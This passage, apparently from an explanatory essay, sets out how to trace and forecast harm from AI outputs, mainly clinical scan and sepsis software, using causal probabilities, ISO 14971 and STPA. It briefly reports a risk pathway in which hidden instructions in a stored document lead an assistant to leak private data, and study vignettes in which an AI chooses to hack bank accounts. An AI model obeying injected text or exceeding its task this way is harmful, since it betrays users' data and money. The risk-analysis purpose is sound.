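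Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. On that comparison, Treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients but harms only 10%, because only half of those it kills would have survived untreated. Beckers and colleagues count all 20% as harmed, because the drug killed them before the disease could. They also compare each treatment with the other. Treatment 1 then harms 16% of patients, because 20% die on it and, if the treatments' effects are independent, four fifths of those would have survived on Treatment 2.

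Counting 20% for Treatment 2 seems right, because a drug that kills someone is a cause of their death even if they were likely to die anyway. The 16% is harder to accept. Those patients die of their disease after a treatment that had no effect on them, and calling this harm depends on treating a cure as the default. Beckers and colleagues reply that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. That is a good objection to using no treatment as the default, but it doesn't show that an ineffective drug and a lethal one harm people in the same sense.

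#### Which alternatives were open

The available alternatives matter as much as the default. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car within eight seconds unless it changes course. It could alert Bob, the driver, but he might not take over in time, because the car's design allows a driver ten seconds to do so. The car instead steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have.

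If the only alternatives are the fence and the collision, the car harms Bob by swerving into the fence but doesn't "strictly" harm him, because the collision would have left him worse off. Bob argues that he could have avoided both obstacles if the car had alerted him. If he's right, the car did strictly harm him. A definition of harm can't show whether he's right, but evidence about how drivers react can help.

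### From percentages to a single person

For most real patients nobody can write down the equations, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups. Suppose that 12% of people who received a wrong output were injured, compared with 8% of people who received a correct one. Among 1,000 people with a wrong output there were 120 injuries instead of the expected 80, so 40 were excess:

excess share = (12% − 8%) ÷ 12% = 1/3

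Researchers use the term "probability of necessity" for the chance that someone who received the wrong output and was injured would have escaped injury without that output. If two assumptions hold, this probability equals the excess share, so there is a one-in-three chance for each injured person that the output caused the injury.

One assumption is no confounding, meaning the two groups would have had the same injury rate with the same output. This is doubtful when wrong outputs are more common in difficult cases. If the people who received wrong outputs would have had a 10% injury rate even with correct ones, the share falls to (12 − 10) ÷ 12, or one sixth.

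The other assumption is monotonicity, which here means that a wrong output never protects anyone from injury. This can also fail, since a reading that misses a clot might save a patient who would have bled badly on a blood thinner. At the extreme, wrong outputs could have caused all 120 injuries while protecting 80 other people who would have been injured after a correct output. The excess would still be 40, but the probability of necessity would be 100%. So without monotonicity, one third is only a minimum for that probability.

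*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives the general form of this minimum when there is no confounding:

probability of necessity ≥ 1 − 1/RR

RR is the risk ratio, in this case 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. "More likely than not" means a probability above one half, and 1 − 1/RR exceeds one half only if RR is greater than 2. With a risk of 8% after a correct output, the risk after a wrong one would have to exceed 16%.

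If both assumptions hold, more than a doubling of risk is both necessary and sufficient to show that the output probably caused a given injury. If only the first holds, it is sufficient but not necessary, because at a risk ratio of 1.5 the probability that the output caused the injury could be anywhere from one third to one. A study that finds less than a doubling therefore doesn't show that the output probably didn't cause the injury, unless there is also a good reason to think that wrong outputs protect nobody.

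Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, show that the probability of necessity depends heavily on why some people are injured and others are not. The excess share makes sense if hidden facts about each person determine the outcome in advance. If injury is instead pure chance and no hidden facts affect it, an injury after a wrong output gives no information about whether the same person would have been injured after a correct one. The probability of necessity is then 92%, the share of people with correct outputs who escape injury.

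The same data can therefore support 33% or 92%. Patients clearly differ in ways that affect their recovery, so it is hard to believe that their outcomes are pure chance, but it is also hard to believe that every outcome is settled in advance. Watson and Beckers prove that allowing for chance does not by itself change the older bounds, so the safest statement is still "at least a third". Further assumptions can narrow the range, such as the assumption that no type of patient is certain to be injured or certain to escape injury.

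#### Harm along separate paths

An output that improves the average outcome can still hurt some people, and by several paths. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) place bounds on the share of people whom an intervention makes worse off along each path. In the mediation example, the alert's indirect path runs through the drug, and its direct path covers everything else.

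These shares don't add up to the total. Suppose the direct path harms half of the patients and the indirect path helps them by the same amount, while the reverse is true for the other half. Each path then harms half of the patients, but nobody is worse off overall. Even a randomised trial can't measure the shares exactly, because it can't show how the same person would have fared both with and without the alert.

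Yan and colleagues applied their method to an experiment that offered low-income families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. The outcome was psychological distress among adults. They estimated that the offer made between 4.2% and 93.5% of people worse off indirectly, through its effect on neighbourhood poverty, and between 31.9% and 45.9% worse off by other routes.

The first range is striking because the vouchers improved adults' mental health on average, but it counts any increase in distress as harm, however small. Both ranges also depend on the assumption, usual in mediation analysis, that no unmeasured factor affects both neighbourhood poverty and distress. The experiment did not involve AI, but the second range is discouraging for anyone tracing harm from an AI system's output, because the path through the human action matters most and a range from 4% to 94% excludes very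 little.

### Dividing responsibility

Once an output turns out to be part of a cause, people want to know how large a part. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, describes a formula by Chockler and Halpern:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question. For a but-for cause, N is 0, so its responsibility is 1. When the scan software and the risk score are both wrong, someone would have to correct one before the other made a difference, so N is 1 and each has a responsibility of one half. In an experiment where people played a triangle-counting game, the formula predicted their ratings of each player's responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did.

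These figures need not add up to 1. If a pharmacist carelessly missed an error she would otherwise have caught, her omission and the wrong reading are both but-for causes, and each has a responsibility of 1. An awkward consequence of the formula is that if a hospital or vendor installed ten bad tools that all made the same mistake, each tool's responsibility would fall to one tenth.

Blame depends on what someone knew or believed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame (2014)* gives the example of a group of marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. A marksman who wrongly believes he has the live bullet would assign himself a degree of blame of 1, although his responsibility for the death is 0. Conversely, if a hospital had good reason to trust a tool, the tool's output may be fully responsible for a death in the causal sense even though the hospital deserves little blame.

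Beckers and colleagues likewise treat harm as morally neutral. A doctor who prescribes a reliable standard drug does nothing wrong, but she still harms a patient who has a rare and severe allergic reaction to it. This is a good reason to complete the causal part of a trace before discussing fault, because sympathy for a careful doctor can otherwise lead people to deny that her prescription was a cause.

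#### A proposal for human-AI teams

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) proposes rules for assigning responsibility for errors when an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person to review. It calls an error "inevitable" if a person working alone would also have made it, and "avoidable" otherwise. Under these rules, the person is responsible for an inevitable error if the AI had flagged the case. The AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible for every other error.

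A test of the scheme used chest X-rays, with a weak image classifier as the AI and a stronger one as the doctor. Of 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and only two were inevitable and flagged. Under the scheme, the "doctor" would therefore be responsible for two errors. Since no doctor took part, the counts don't indicate how errors would divide in a hospital.

The scheme isn't purely causal, because it assigns responsibility for the 83 unflagged errors. Flagging them would have changed nothing, since the stronger classifier would have made the same mistakes. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think a trustworthy AI should ask for help when it might be needed. That is a reasonable standard of conduct for designers, but it belongs in the discussion of fault.

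The rules also work poorly for decision support. They assign avoidable errors to the AI side because a person would have prevented them if the AI had flagged the case for human review. In a harmful reversal, the person was already looking at the case, so a flag would not have helped. The scheme has no separate category for this kind of error.

### Whom people call the cause

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how ordinary people judge such chains. Participants in the UK and the US read stories in which someone's bank account was hacked, then rated each party as a cause on a scale from 0 to 100. When a user asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to hack accounts, the average rating was 80 for the AI and 42 for the user. When the user told the AI to hack accounts, the average was 62 for the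 AI and 82 for the user.

The experiment closest to decision support reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out. When the AI told the person to hack accounts, participants rated the person at about 83 and the AI at about 57. When the AI only told the person to make money and the person chose to hack accounts, the person's rating rose above 90 and the AI's fell below 30.

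These ratings reflect more than the but-for test. When the AI specified the hacking, participants thought the loss would have been about as likely without the AI's instruction as without the person's act, but they rated the person as much more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer than an AI to refuse an instruction. If so, the causation ratings were partly judgements about control, which is closer to blame.

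Causal ratings also depend on how the story describes the AI. In another experiment, the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's average rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, even though the user's request to make money stayed the same. Adding a negligent developer to the story also lowered the user's rating but left the AI's largely unchanged.

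The results might be different for a doctor who trusts a wrong reading, because the doctor, unlike a bank robber, commits no crime and has no bad intentions. Carro and Lagnado cite a healthcare study in which people judged humans and AI systems about equally. Still, their findings are a reason for investigators to be careful with witness statements. A nurse who says "the doctor caused it" may be reporting who was free to act differently. To establish causation, an investigator should ask her what the doctor saw and when.

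## Estimating risk before deployment and choosing safeguards

A hospital considering buying the chest scan software can work forwards through the causal chain, before any patient has been harmed, by estimating how often each step would occur among its patients. This gives a forecast for the group and helps the hospital see where a safeguard would do the most good.

### Multiplying along the chain

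For a wrong output to injure someone through a doctor who would otherwise have got it right, four things have to happen. The probability of all four is a product in which each factor depends on the ones before it:

risk of injury = P(output is wrong) × P(person would otherwise be right, given a wrong output) × P(person follows the output, given both) × P(wrong action injures, given all three)

The last factor should be the added risk compared with the right action, because some patients get worse whatever the doctor does.

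The following illustration uses 10,000 scans. Its only measured rate is 35.4%, which is how often physicians in a study by Chanda and colleagues abandoned a right answer when the AI assistant wrongly contradicted them.

| Step | Rate | Basis | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's reading is wrong | 5% | assumption | 500 |
| The doctor would have been right without it | 70% | assumption | 350 |
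| She follows the wrong reading | 35.4% | dermatology study | 124 |
| The wrong action injures the patient | 10% | assumption | 12 |

Even the measured rate involves an assumption, namely that doctors reading scans behave like dermatologists answering multiple-choice questions.

The same kind of multiplication gives the benefit. The software is right on 9,500 scans, and doctors alone would get 30% of those wrong, or 2,850. If they adopt the right reading in 64.3% of those cases, as the dermatology physicians did, they avoid 1,833 wrong actions and about 183 injuries. Overall, the software would reduce total injuries from 300 to about 129.

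The 500 errors cause 12 more injuries than having no software would. They cause about 22 more than correct readings would, because some doctors who were wrong at first would have corrected themselves if the software had been right.

The formula also leaves out some paths to harm. For example, the dermatology physicians dropped six of 473 right answers even though the assistant agreed with them. In the example, the software and the doctor are both right on 6,650 scans. If the software caused reversals at that rate, it would add about 84 wrong actions and eight injuries, not much less than the 12 injuries from its errors. Some of the six reversals were probably ordinary second thoughts, so eight is a rough upper guess.

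#### The two factors in ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, allows a shorter version of this product. As BSI explains in its paper on the standard, the probability of harm can be split into P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the probability that this situation leads to harm:

P = P1 × P2

If the hazardous situation is a patient going without a drug he needs, the first three factors make up P1, which is 1.24%, and P2 is 10%. If it is a wrong reading on the doctor's screen, P1 is 5% and P2 is about 2.5%. The product is 0.12% either way. The first split is better for tracing because the second combines the doctor's behaviour and the course of the disease in P2, and a manufacturer could then treat both as medical facts beyond its control.

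BSI describes the split as helpful but not mandatory. Bills and O'Leary (2023) discuss the limits of such tools in a forum exchange, *Probability of Occurrence*, where O'Leary calls P1 and P2 "pedagogical and not practical". That seems fair if someone has to guess both numbers. The four-factor version is more practical because people can design a study for each factor.

The first factor, the probability that the software fails, is also hard to estimate. IMDRF (2025) notes that there is no broad consensus on how to quantify it, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the other factors. In the example, this gives about 25 injuries per 1,000 wrong readings. That figure can help compare safeguards against reliance on the software, but it can't show whether the software does more good than harm, because setting the probability to 1 treats every reading as wrong. A hospital can usually estimate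 the error rate of a model that reads scans by testing it on the hospital's own past scans, though the rate may change when the scanners or patients change.

BSI also advises assessing different hazardous situations separately and including milder harms, which may be common enough to carry more risk than the worst case. The scan software needs at least one more calculation, for patients who have no clot, are given a blood thinner because the software reports one, and then bleed.

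### When people and software fail on the same cases

The product is exact as long as each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. The example doesn't meet this condition, because it uses 70%, the doctors' accuracy on all scans, for the scans that the software gets wrong. This would be right only if the two kinds of error were independent, but faint clots are hard for both the software and the doctors to detect.

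The counts from the dermatology study show the problem. Physicians' first answers were right in 473 of the 644 decisions where the assistant was right (73%), but in only 48 of the 92 where it was wrong (52%). Suppose the overlap is stronger for scans, and doctors are right in just 40% of the cases the software gets wrong while still being right in 70% overall:

| Per 10,000 scans | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
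|---|---|---|
| Injuries caused by following wrong readings | 12 | 7 |
| Injuries avoided by adopting right readings | 183 | 174 |
| Total injuries with the software | 129 | 133 |

The overlap reduces the harm, because a doctor who would have missed the clot anyway has no correct answer to abandon. It also slightly reduces the benefit. The bias can go the other way if the software makes odd mistakes that doctors easily spot. If doctors alone would be right in 95% of the cases the software gets wrong, the software causes 17 injuries, although doctors might also be harder to mislead in such cases.

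The later factors are connected too. The dermatology physicians abandoned right answers 65% of the time when a citation seemed to support the wrong one, and 8% of the time without such a citation. With the original assumptions otherwise unchanged, the first rate would give 23 injuries and the second would give three. The average of 35.4% is therefore safe to use only if the new system's errors look convincing about as often as the old one's did.

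#### A group that only loses

Now suppose all 500 wrong readings are for patients who have had part of a lung removed, because the software learned from scans of people with whole lungs. The software is wrong about every such patient. Without it, doctors would be right about 200 of these patients and wrong about 300, which leads to 30 injuries. With it, they abandon the right answer for 71 of the 200, and injuries rise to 37.

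No patient in this group can benefit, because the software never gives their doctors a correct reading. Across all 10,000 patients, injuries still fall from 300 to 133. Anyone who looked only at the total would approve the software. The total is correct, but it combines 174 injuries avoided in one set of patients with seven added in another.

Real groups are rarely this unlucky, but a system can harm a group on balance even if it is right about some of its members. If we use the dermatology reliance rates and assume that the doctors' and software's errors are independent, doctors who are right 70% of the time benefit unless the software is wrong in more than about 44% of cases. Doctors who are right 95% of the time start to lose once it is wrong in more than about 9%, because they have few mistakes to correct and many right answers to give up. A system that helps a general clinic could therefore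 do harm in a specialist unit, even with the same error rate. Specialists may be harder to sway, which would reduce the harm, but that would need to be tested.

### Which number to measure first

A forecast of "12 injuries" is more precise than its ingredients. One way to see how much each of them matters is to vary one factor at a time and leave the others alone:

| Factor | Range tried | Basis of the range | Injuries caused |
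|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings | 3–8% | assumption | 7–20 |
| Doctor otherwise right | 40–95% | assumption | 7–17 |
| Doctor follows the wrong reading | 21.6–49.0% | study's 95% confidence interval | 8–17 |
| Wrong action injures | 1–20% | assumption | 1–25 |

Multiplying the low ends of all four factors' ranges gives fewer than one injury, and multiplying the high ends gives about 74, but neither result is likely. Analysts usually run a simulation instead, which draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the combined uncertainty. If factors are related, the simulation should draw their values together, for example by pairing high error rates with difficult cases.

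When an estimate multiplies several factors, the factor with the largest ratio between its high and low ends contributes most to the uncertainty. Here that is the injury rate, whose high end is 20 times its low end. The rate also varies a lot by condition. In the Kenyan clinics, most treatment errors did not stop patients from feeling better within about a week, whereas an injury rate of 10% is probably too low for an untreated lung clot.

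The injury rate matters less for deciding whether to buy the software, because it multiplies the injuries avoided as well as those caused. The software prevents almost 15 wrong actions for each one it causes. At any injury rate, it therefore prevents more injuries than it causes, unless the wrong actions it causes are about 15 times as dangerous as those it prevents.

For that decision, the best thing to measure first is probably how often doctors working without the software would be right in the cases it gets wrong, measured separately for each group of patients. This rate determines which patients would be worse off with the software, and it is fairly easy to find. The hospital runs the software on old scans with known diagnoses, collects the ones it misreads, mixes them with others and asks its own doctors to read them without the software. This also gives the software's error rate at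 that hospital.

### Pathway modelling for general-purpose AI

The hospital knows who will see the output and what they might do with it. But nobody can list everyone who will act on a general-purpose chatbot's answers, so its developers first have to find the causal chains worth estimating.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from nuclear power and spaceflight. Engineers assessing a nuclear plant identify sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and estimate the probability of each. For AI, assessors start from a feature of the system, such as a capability, specialist knowledge or internet access, and trace a pathway from it to harm. They work forwards with event trees, which branch at each step, and backwards from harms with fault trees.

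In one of the paper's pathways, an assistant takes in an outside document in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The assistant stores the document, retrieves it later when a user asks a routine question, and then forwards private data to an outsider. This chain has no human decision between output and harm, but the method can include one as an intermediate step. Assessors using the method should look for harms from competence as well as incompetence, because a search limited to wrong outputs would miss cases where the system does a harmful task well.

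Wisakanto and colleagues estimate the likelihood of a pathway as in the scan example, by multiplying the conditional probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. They warn that one step can change the likelihood of later ones, and that the number of opportunities matters. The risk in the scan example is about 1 in 800 per scan, but over 10,000 scans at least one patient will almost certainly be injured, so an estimate is nearly useless without its unit, such as per scan or per 10,000 scans.

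Assessors choose from broad likelihood bands because unprecedented events can't be estimated precisely. They record their evidence, their assumptions and how sensitive the result is to them. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasoning, they use the highest estimate. This method suits a search for catastrophes, where the worst mistake is to overlook one. It is less suitable for choosing safeguards in a clinic, because a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 covers 10 to 100 injuries per 10,000 scans. The risk level also leaves out injuries the system prevents. The accompanying spreadsheet was still in initial user testing, so it is unclear how closely separate teams would agree.

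#### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to comply with the AI Act, makes pathways to harm part of a formal process. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk, modelling them with state-of-the-art methods, and estimating the probability and severity of harm. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model's capabilities, and people getting around safeguards. Hoffmann suggests her six mechanisms of harm as a starting point for the required risk modelling.

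The code accepts risk estimates in different forms, from a probability distribution to a matrix entry such as "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. A developer could apparently meet this part of the code without giving a rate for any link in the causal chain. This is understandable for risks that nobody knows how to quantify, but it makes the safety margin hard for an outsider to check.

The chapter also has a narrow scope. The European Commission says it is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed there would be about five to 15. It covers models rather than the systems built on them, so a hospital's scan software would normally fall outside it, although developers should consider how others might integrate a model. Of the four risks every signatory must assess, harmful manipulation is closest to the first link because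 it concerns changes in what people believe and do.

### Matching safeguards to links

BSI's *Medical device software* describes much of software risk management as finding the sequences of events that lead to a hazardous situation, and the points where something could interrupt them. Each factor in the formula is such a point. A safeguard should come with a claim about which factor it changes, and with a way to test that claim:

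| Point in the chain | Safeguard | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | better model; no output for untested kinds of case | error rate on local cases, by group |
| Person forms a view | independent first judgement, recorded before the output appears | how often right first judgements survive |
| Person believes the output | clearer presentation, warnings, better citations | both reliance rates, measured with planted errors |
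| Person acts against her own view | authority, time and protection to override | what staff do when they disagree |
| Action leads to lasting harm | second check before irreversible steps; appeal | share of wrong actions reversed in time |
| Whole chain | outcome monitoring | results compared with the forecast, by group |

ISO 14971 ranks risk controls by type. Manufacturers should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and rely on warnings and training only for the risks that remain. They must verify that each control works, re-estimate the remaining risk and check that the control has not created new risks.

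**Output quality** comes first on this ranking. Halving the software's error rate would halve the injuries it causes, from 12 to six. In the lung surgery example, switching the software off for those 500 patients would be easier and would prevent all seven added injuries without losing any benefit. BSI lists restricting a device's intended use as an option when the remaining risk is too high, but a hospital would think of it only if it had looked at this group separately.

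**Presentation** is harder to get right, because a change that protects people from wrong outputs can also lead them to reject right ones. Suppose the hospital removed anything that made readings look well supported, and doctors then behaved like the dermatology physicians who saw no supporting citation. They would abandon only 8% of their right answers, so injuries caused would fall from 12 to three. But they would adopt only 34% of right readings, so injuries avoided would fall from 183 to 97. The change would prevent about ten injuries but allow 86 others. The study did not randomise citations, so these numbers only illustrate why an overall score, like the one in the warning-cue trial, isn't enough to judge a safeguard of this kind.

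**An independent first judgement** gives the doctor a position to defend and the hospital a record of what she thought. The dermatology physicians also answered first, so the 35.4% already includes whatever protection this gives, and risk assessors need to avoid counting it twice.

**Authority to override** matters when the doctor already knows the output is wrong, as with the opioid scores that doctors felt unable to ignore. Managers can compare what happens to someone who overrides the system mistakenly with what happens to someone who makes an equally serious mistake by following it. If only the first person has to explain the mistake, staff will learn to follow the system.

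**Appeal** comes after the action, so it can restore a benefit payment but can't undo a death. Hoffmann recommends that organisations using AI offer complaint procedures with human review, because many people lack the resources to go to court. Appeals can also provide evidence about the first link in the causal chain. After one US defendant's sentence was reduced on appeal, the judge admitted that a risk score had influenced him to give the original, harsher sentence.

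Appeals help only the people who use them, and only if winning undoes the damage. If one in ten wronged people appeals and reviewers correct 60% of those cases, 94% of the wrong decisions stand. Hoffmann describes how groups of TikTok users reported videos by minority creators to trigger automatic removal. Penalties became more severe the more often users flagged a creator's posts, even when an appeal found no violation. An appeal that restores the video but leaves the flag on the record repairs only part of the harm.

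### Why a human check earns no automatic credit

In the scan example, the 12 injuries are those that remain after a doctor has reviewed every reading. Risk assessments often include the line "a human reviews every output", but reducing the figure for that reason would count the doctor's review twice.

How much a second reviewer helps, if at all, depends on whether the two people make independent mistakes. Suppose a wrong reading leads to a wrong action only if both doctors accept it, and each would do so 35.4% of the time. If their errors are independent, both accept it in about 12.5% of cases, and injuries fall from 12 to about four. If the same convincing image misleads both doctors, the second prevents none of the 12 injuries.

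Two people also had to agree on each flagged English test in the United Kingdom, and they still rejected more than half. Hoffmann points out that the biases that probably affected these two people are hard to detect in single decisions but become visible across many, and that clearly nobody examined the decisions together.

The usual remedies for weak checking are also too unreliable to count on without testing. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations, often added to reduce overreliance, sometimes made cognitive biases worse. In other work, people who knew less about AI relied on it more, while people who knew more tended to distrust it too much and made less accurate decisions.

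A risk estimate should therefore give no credit for a proposed human check until someone has measured its effect. Before deployment, the hospital can plant known errors among past cases and count how many the reviewers catch, and how many correct outputs they wrongly reject. The reviewers should have the same screens, time limits and workload as they would in practice, since a check that works with ten minutes per case may fail with one. The measured rates can then go into the formula. More generally, the EU code calls for developers to test how well safeguards work and how likely they are to stop working.

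Once the system is in use, the hospital can compare the forecast with what happens. ISO 14971 calls for manufacturers to collect such information actively instead of waiting for complaints, and to reassess a risk if the old estimate no longer holds. But counting injuries is a slow way to discover a problem in a small group. Among the 500 lung surgery patients, the software raises injuries from 30 to 37, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. It also leads doctors to abandon 71 correct judgements in the same group. The hospital could detect that pattern much more easily if it recorded doctors' first judgements and later confirmed the diagnoses.

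## When a single chain misdescribes the harm

The forecast for the scan software treats every scan separately, with one reading, one doctor and one patient. It leaves out the possibility that a year of good readings makes the doctor less careful, or that this year's deaths become training data for next year's software. Critics think chain models routinely miss effects like these.

### Where a chain starts and stops

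In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson accepts that chains of events work well for broken parts and fairly simple systems. She objects that in complex systems the result depends too much on the investigator. Someone can always add an earlier event, so the "root cause" is just where the investigator stopped. Investigators who want somebody to blame tend to stop when they find a suitable person.

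Investigators can also choose how to explain the links between events. In 1995 an American Airlines plane crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo, and then typed "R" into the flight computer. That was the code for a different beacon near Bogotá, so the plane turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for how the request led to the wrong entry. They include the crew's failure to check it, a chart that gave Rozo's code as R when the computer needed ROZO, weak training by the airline, and the lack of an international standard for navigation data. All seven fit the same two events, and an investigator's choice among them may depend mostly on who she works for.

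This is a good argument against naming one root cause, but a weaker one against chains. The seven explanations can all be true, and investigators can test each separately. If the chart had given the code ROZO, for example, the pilot would probably have typed it.

The starting point is also less arbitrary when the question is narrow. To find out whether a wrong reading harmed a patient, an investigator starts from the reading, and why it was wrong doesn't change the answer. She has to trace the causes much further back if she wants to prevent the next case.

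Leveson's example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. A maintenance worker left out a safety disk while washing pipes. But in the preceding years the company had shut down refrigeration, postponed maintenance and cut staff, and a similar leak had happened a year earlier with less terrible results. Leveson argues that if the worker had put the disk in, something else would have set off a disaster. A but-for test would correctly identify the missing disk as a cause of that night's leak, but a company relying on that result would focus on the wrong repair.

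### STPA on an early-warning system

Leveson instead treats accidents as failures of control. In a passage reproduced in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), she attributes them to "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints" on behaviour that affects safety, at every level from design to operation. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which she developed with John Thomas, is a procedure based on this idea.

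In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to software under development at a Dutch hospital. The software predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous illness caused by infection, in premature babies before a doctor suspects it. Early diagnosis is difficult because the symptoms resemble those of other conditions and blood tests detect the illness only once it is well advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion. Because antibiotics have side effects, a false alarm can harm a baby, as can a missed case. At the time of the analysis, the software was running in the background and doctors were not using its output.

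The analysis has four steps:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is damage to something people value. Here the main one is a baby's death or injury, and the others include lost time and lost privacy. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, such as a doctor diagnosing sepsis too late. The analysts also draw a boundary around what they will examine. In this case they drew three, around data collection, model development and clinical use.
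2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who can direct or constrain whom, and what information comes back. If doctors may ignore the alarm, they are at the top and the software only informs them. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the software moves above them.
3. **List unsafe control actions.** For each instruction in the diagram, the analysts ask how it could lead to a hazard if someone fails to give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
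4. **Find loss scenarios.** These explain why an unsafe action might happen, for instance because feedback is missing or a doctor misunderstands what the alarm means.

For clinical use, the third step produced twelve unsafe actions, which fall into three groups:

| Control action | Missing | Wrong or unnecessary | Badly timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders a blood test | no test when the baby needs one | test without good reason | too early or too late |
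| Doctor diagnoses and prescribes | no treatment despite sepsis | treatment after misreading the risk | too early or too late |
| Software alerts the doctor | no alarm despite high risk | false alarm, or too many alarms | too late |

Suppose the software correctly raises an alarm about a baby, the doctor ignores it and the baby dies. A chain that starts from this baby contains a correct output and a careless doctor. But one of the loss scenarios is that frequent false alarms teach clinicians to ignore or disable the alerts. In that case, the outputs that caused the harm would be hundreds of earlier false alarms about other babies, who may not have been harmed themselves.

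Another hazard is that some entries in hospital records exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Software trained on these records could do well in tests by detecting the doctor's suspicion, but then fail to give a warning before anyone suspects sepsis, as it is meant to. A chain can include this cause, but nothing in the baby's file would lead an investigator to it.

Rismani and colleagues also point out that a model could perform acceptably when audited alone even if clinicians trust it too much or misread it. They are right, but this gives their approach an advantage over model audits, not over causal chains, because the first link in a chain covers how the clinician responds.

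STPA does not remove the investigator's choices either. The boundary depends partly on what information the analysts have, and in the clinical diagram they left out nurses and parents for simplicity. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values affect the result, and suggest comparing different analysts' lists. The method also describes every relationship as control and feedback, which suits a doctor ordering a test better than two doctors discussing a case. Most importantly for tracing, it produces a list of ways harm could happen, and someone still has to test links to find out which of them did happen.

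### Predictions that come true because people act on them

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts survival in patients with severe lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant. She does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the developers retrain the model on the new records, and it now predicts a 0% chance for patients like her.

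Dating each event turns the loop into a longer chain, in which an early prediction affects treatment, treatment affects deaths, and the developers' decision to retrain on those deaths affects later predictions. But the loop weakens the evidence for the second link, from withholding ECMO to the death. Once doctors stop giving ECMO to a group of patients, nobody has recent records of how those patients would do with it, and improvements in ECMO go unnoticed.

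Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prediction "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. The second link holds only in the transformative case, but in both cases the record shows a pessimistic prediction followed by a death.

#### Accuracy can rise while patients die

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the usual check on a model's accuracy can miss this harm. In their main example, a hospital wants to give fewer cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects. It decides to keep the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong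 group.

Some invented numbers show what happens. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours:

| Patients alive after six months | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, but the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. A common measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups.

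A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But retraining would correct the prediction to 20%, and the gap would disappear while the deaths continued. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model stays perfectly calibrated after it starts guiding treatment, either it has not changed anyone's treatment or the changes made no difference to outcomes.

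Feedback can also make a useful system look inaccurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond with fluids and drugs that keep the blood pressure up, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A hospital that judged the model only by its accuracy might switch it off even though it was saving lives.

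A change in AUC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the previous policy. For a simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what each combination implies:

| Before the model | With the model, doctors treat | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyone treated | only patients with a good outlook | harmful | beneficial |
| nobody treated | only patients with a good outlook | beneficial | harmful |
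| everyone treated | only high-risk patients | beneficial | harmful |
| nobody treated | only high-risk patients | harmful | beneficial |

The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Few hospitals meet all these conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking systems that hospitals introduced without a proper evaluation. For new systems, they prefer trials that randomise which caregivers have access, like the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

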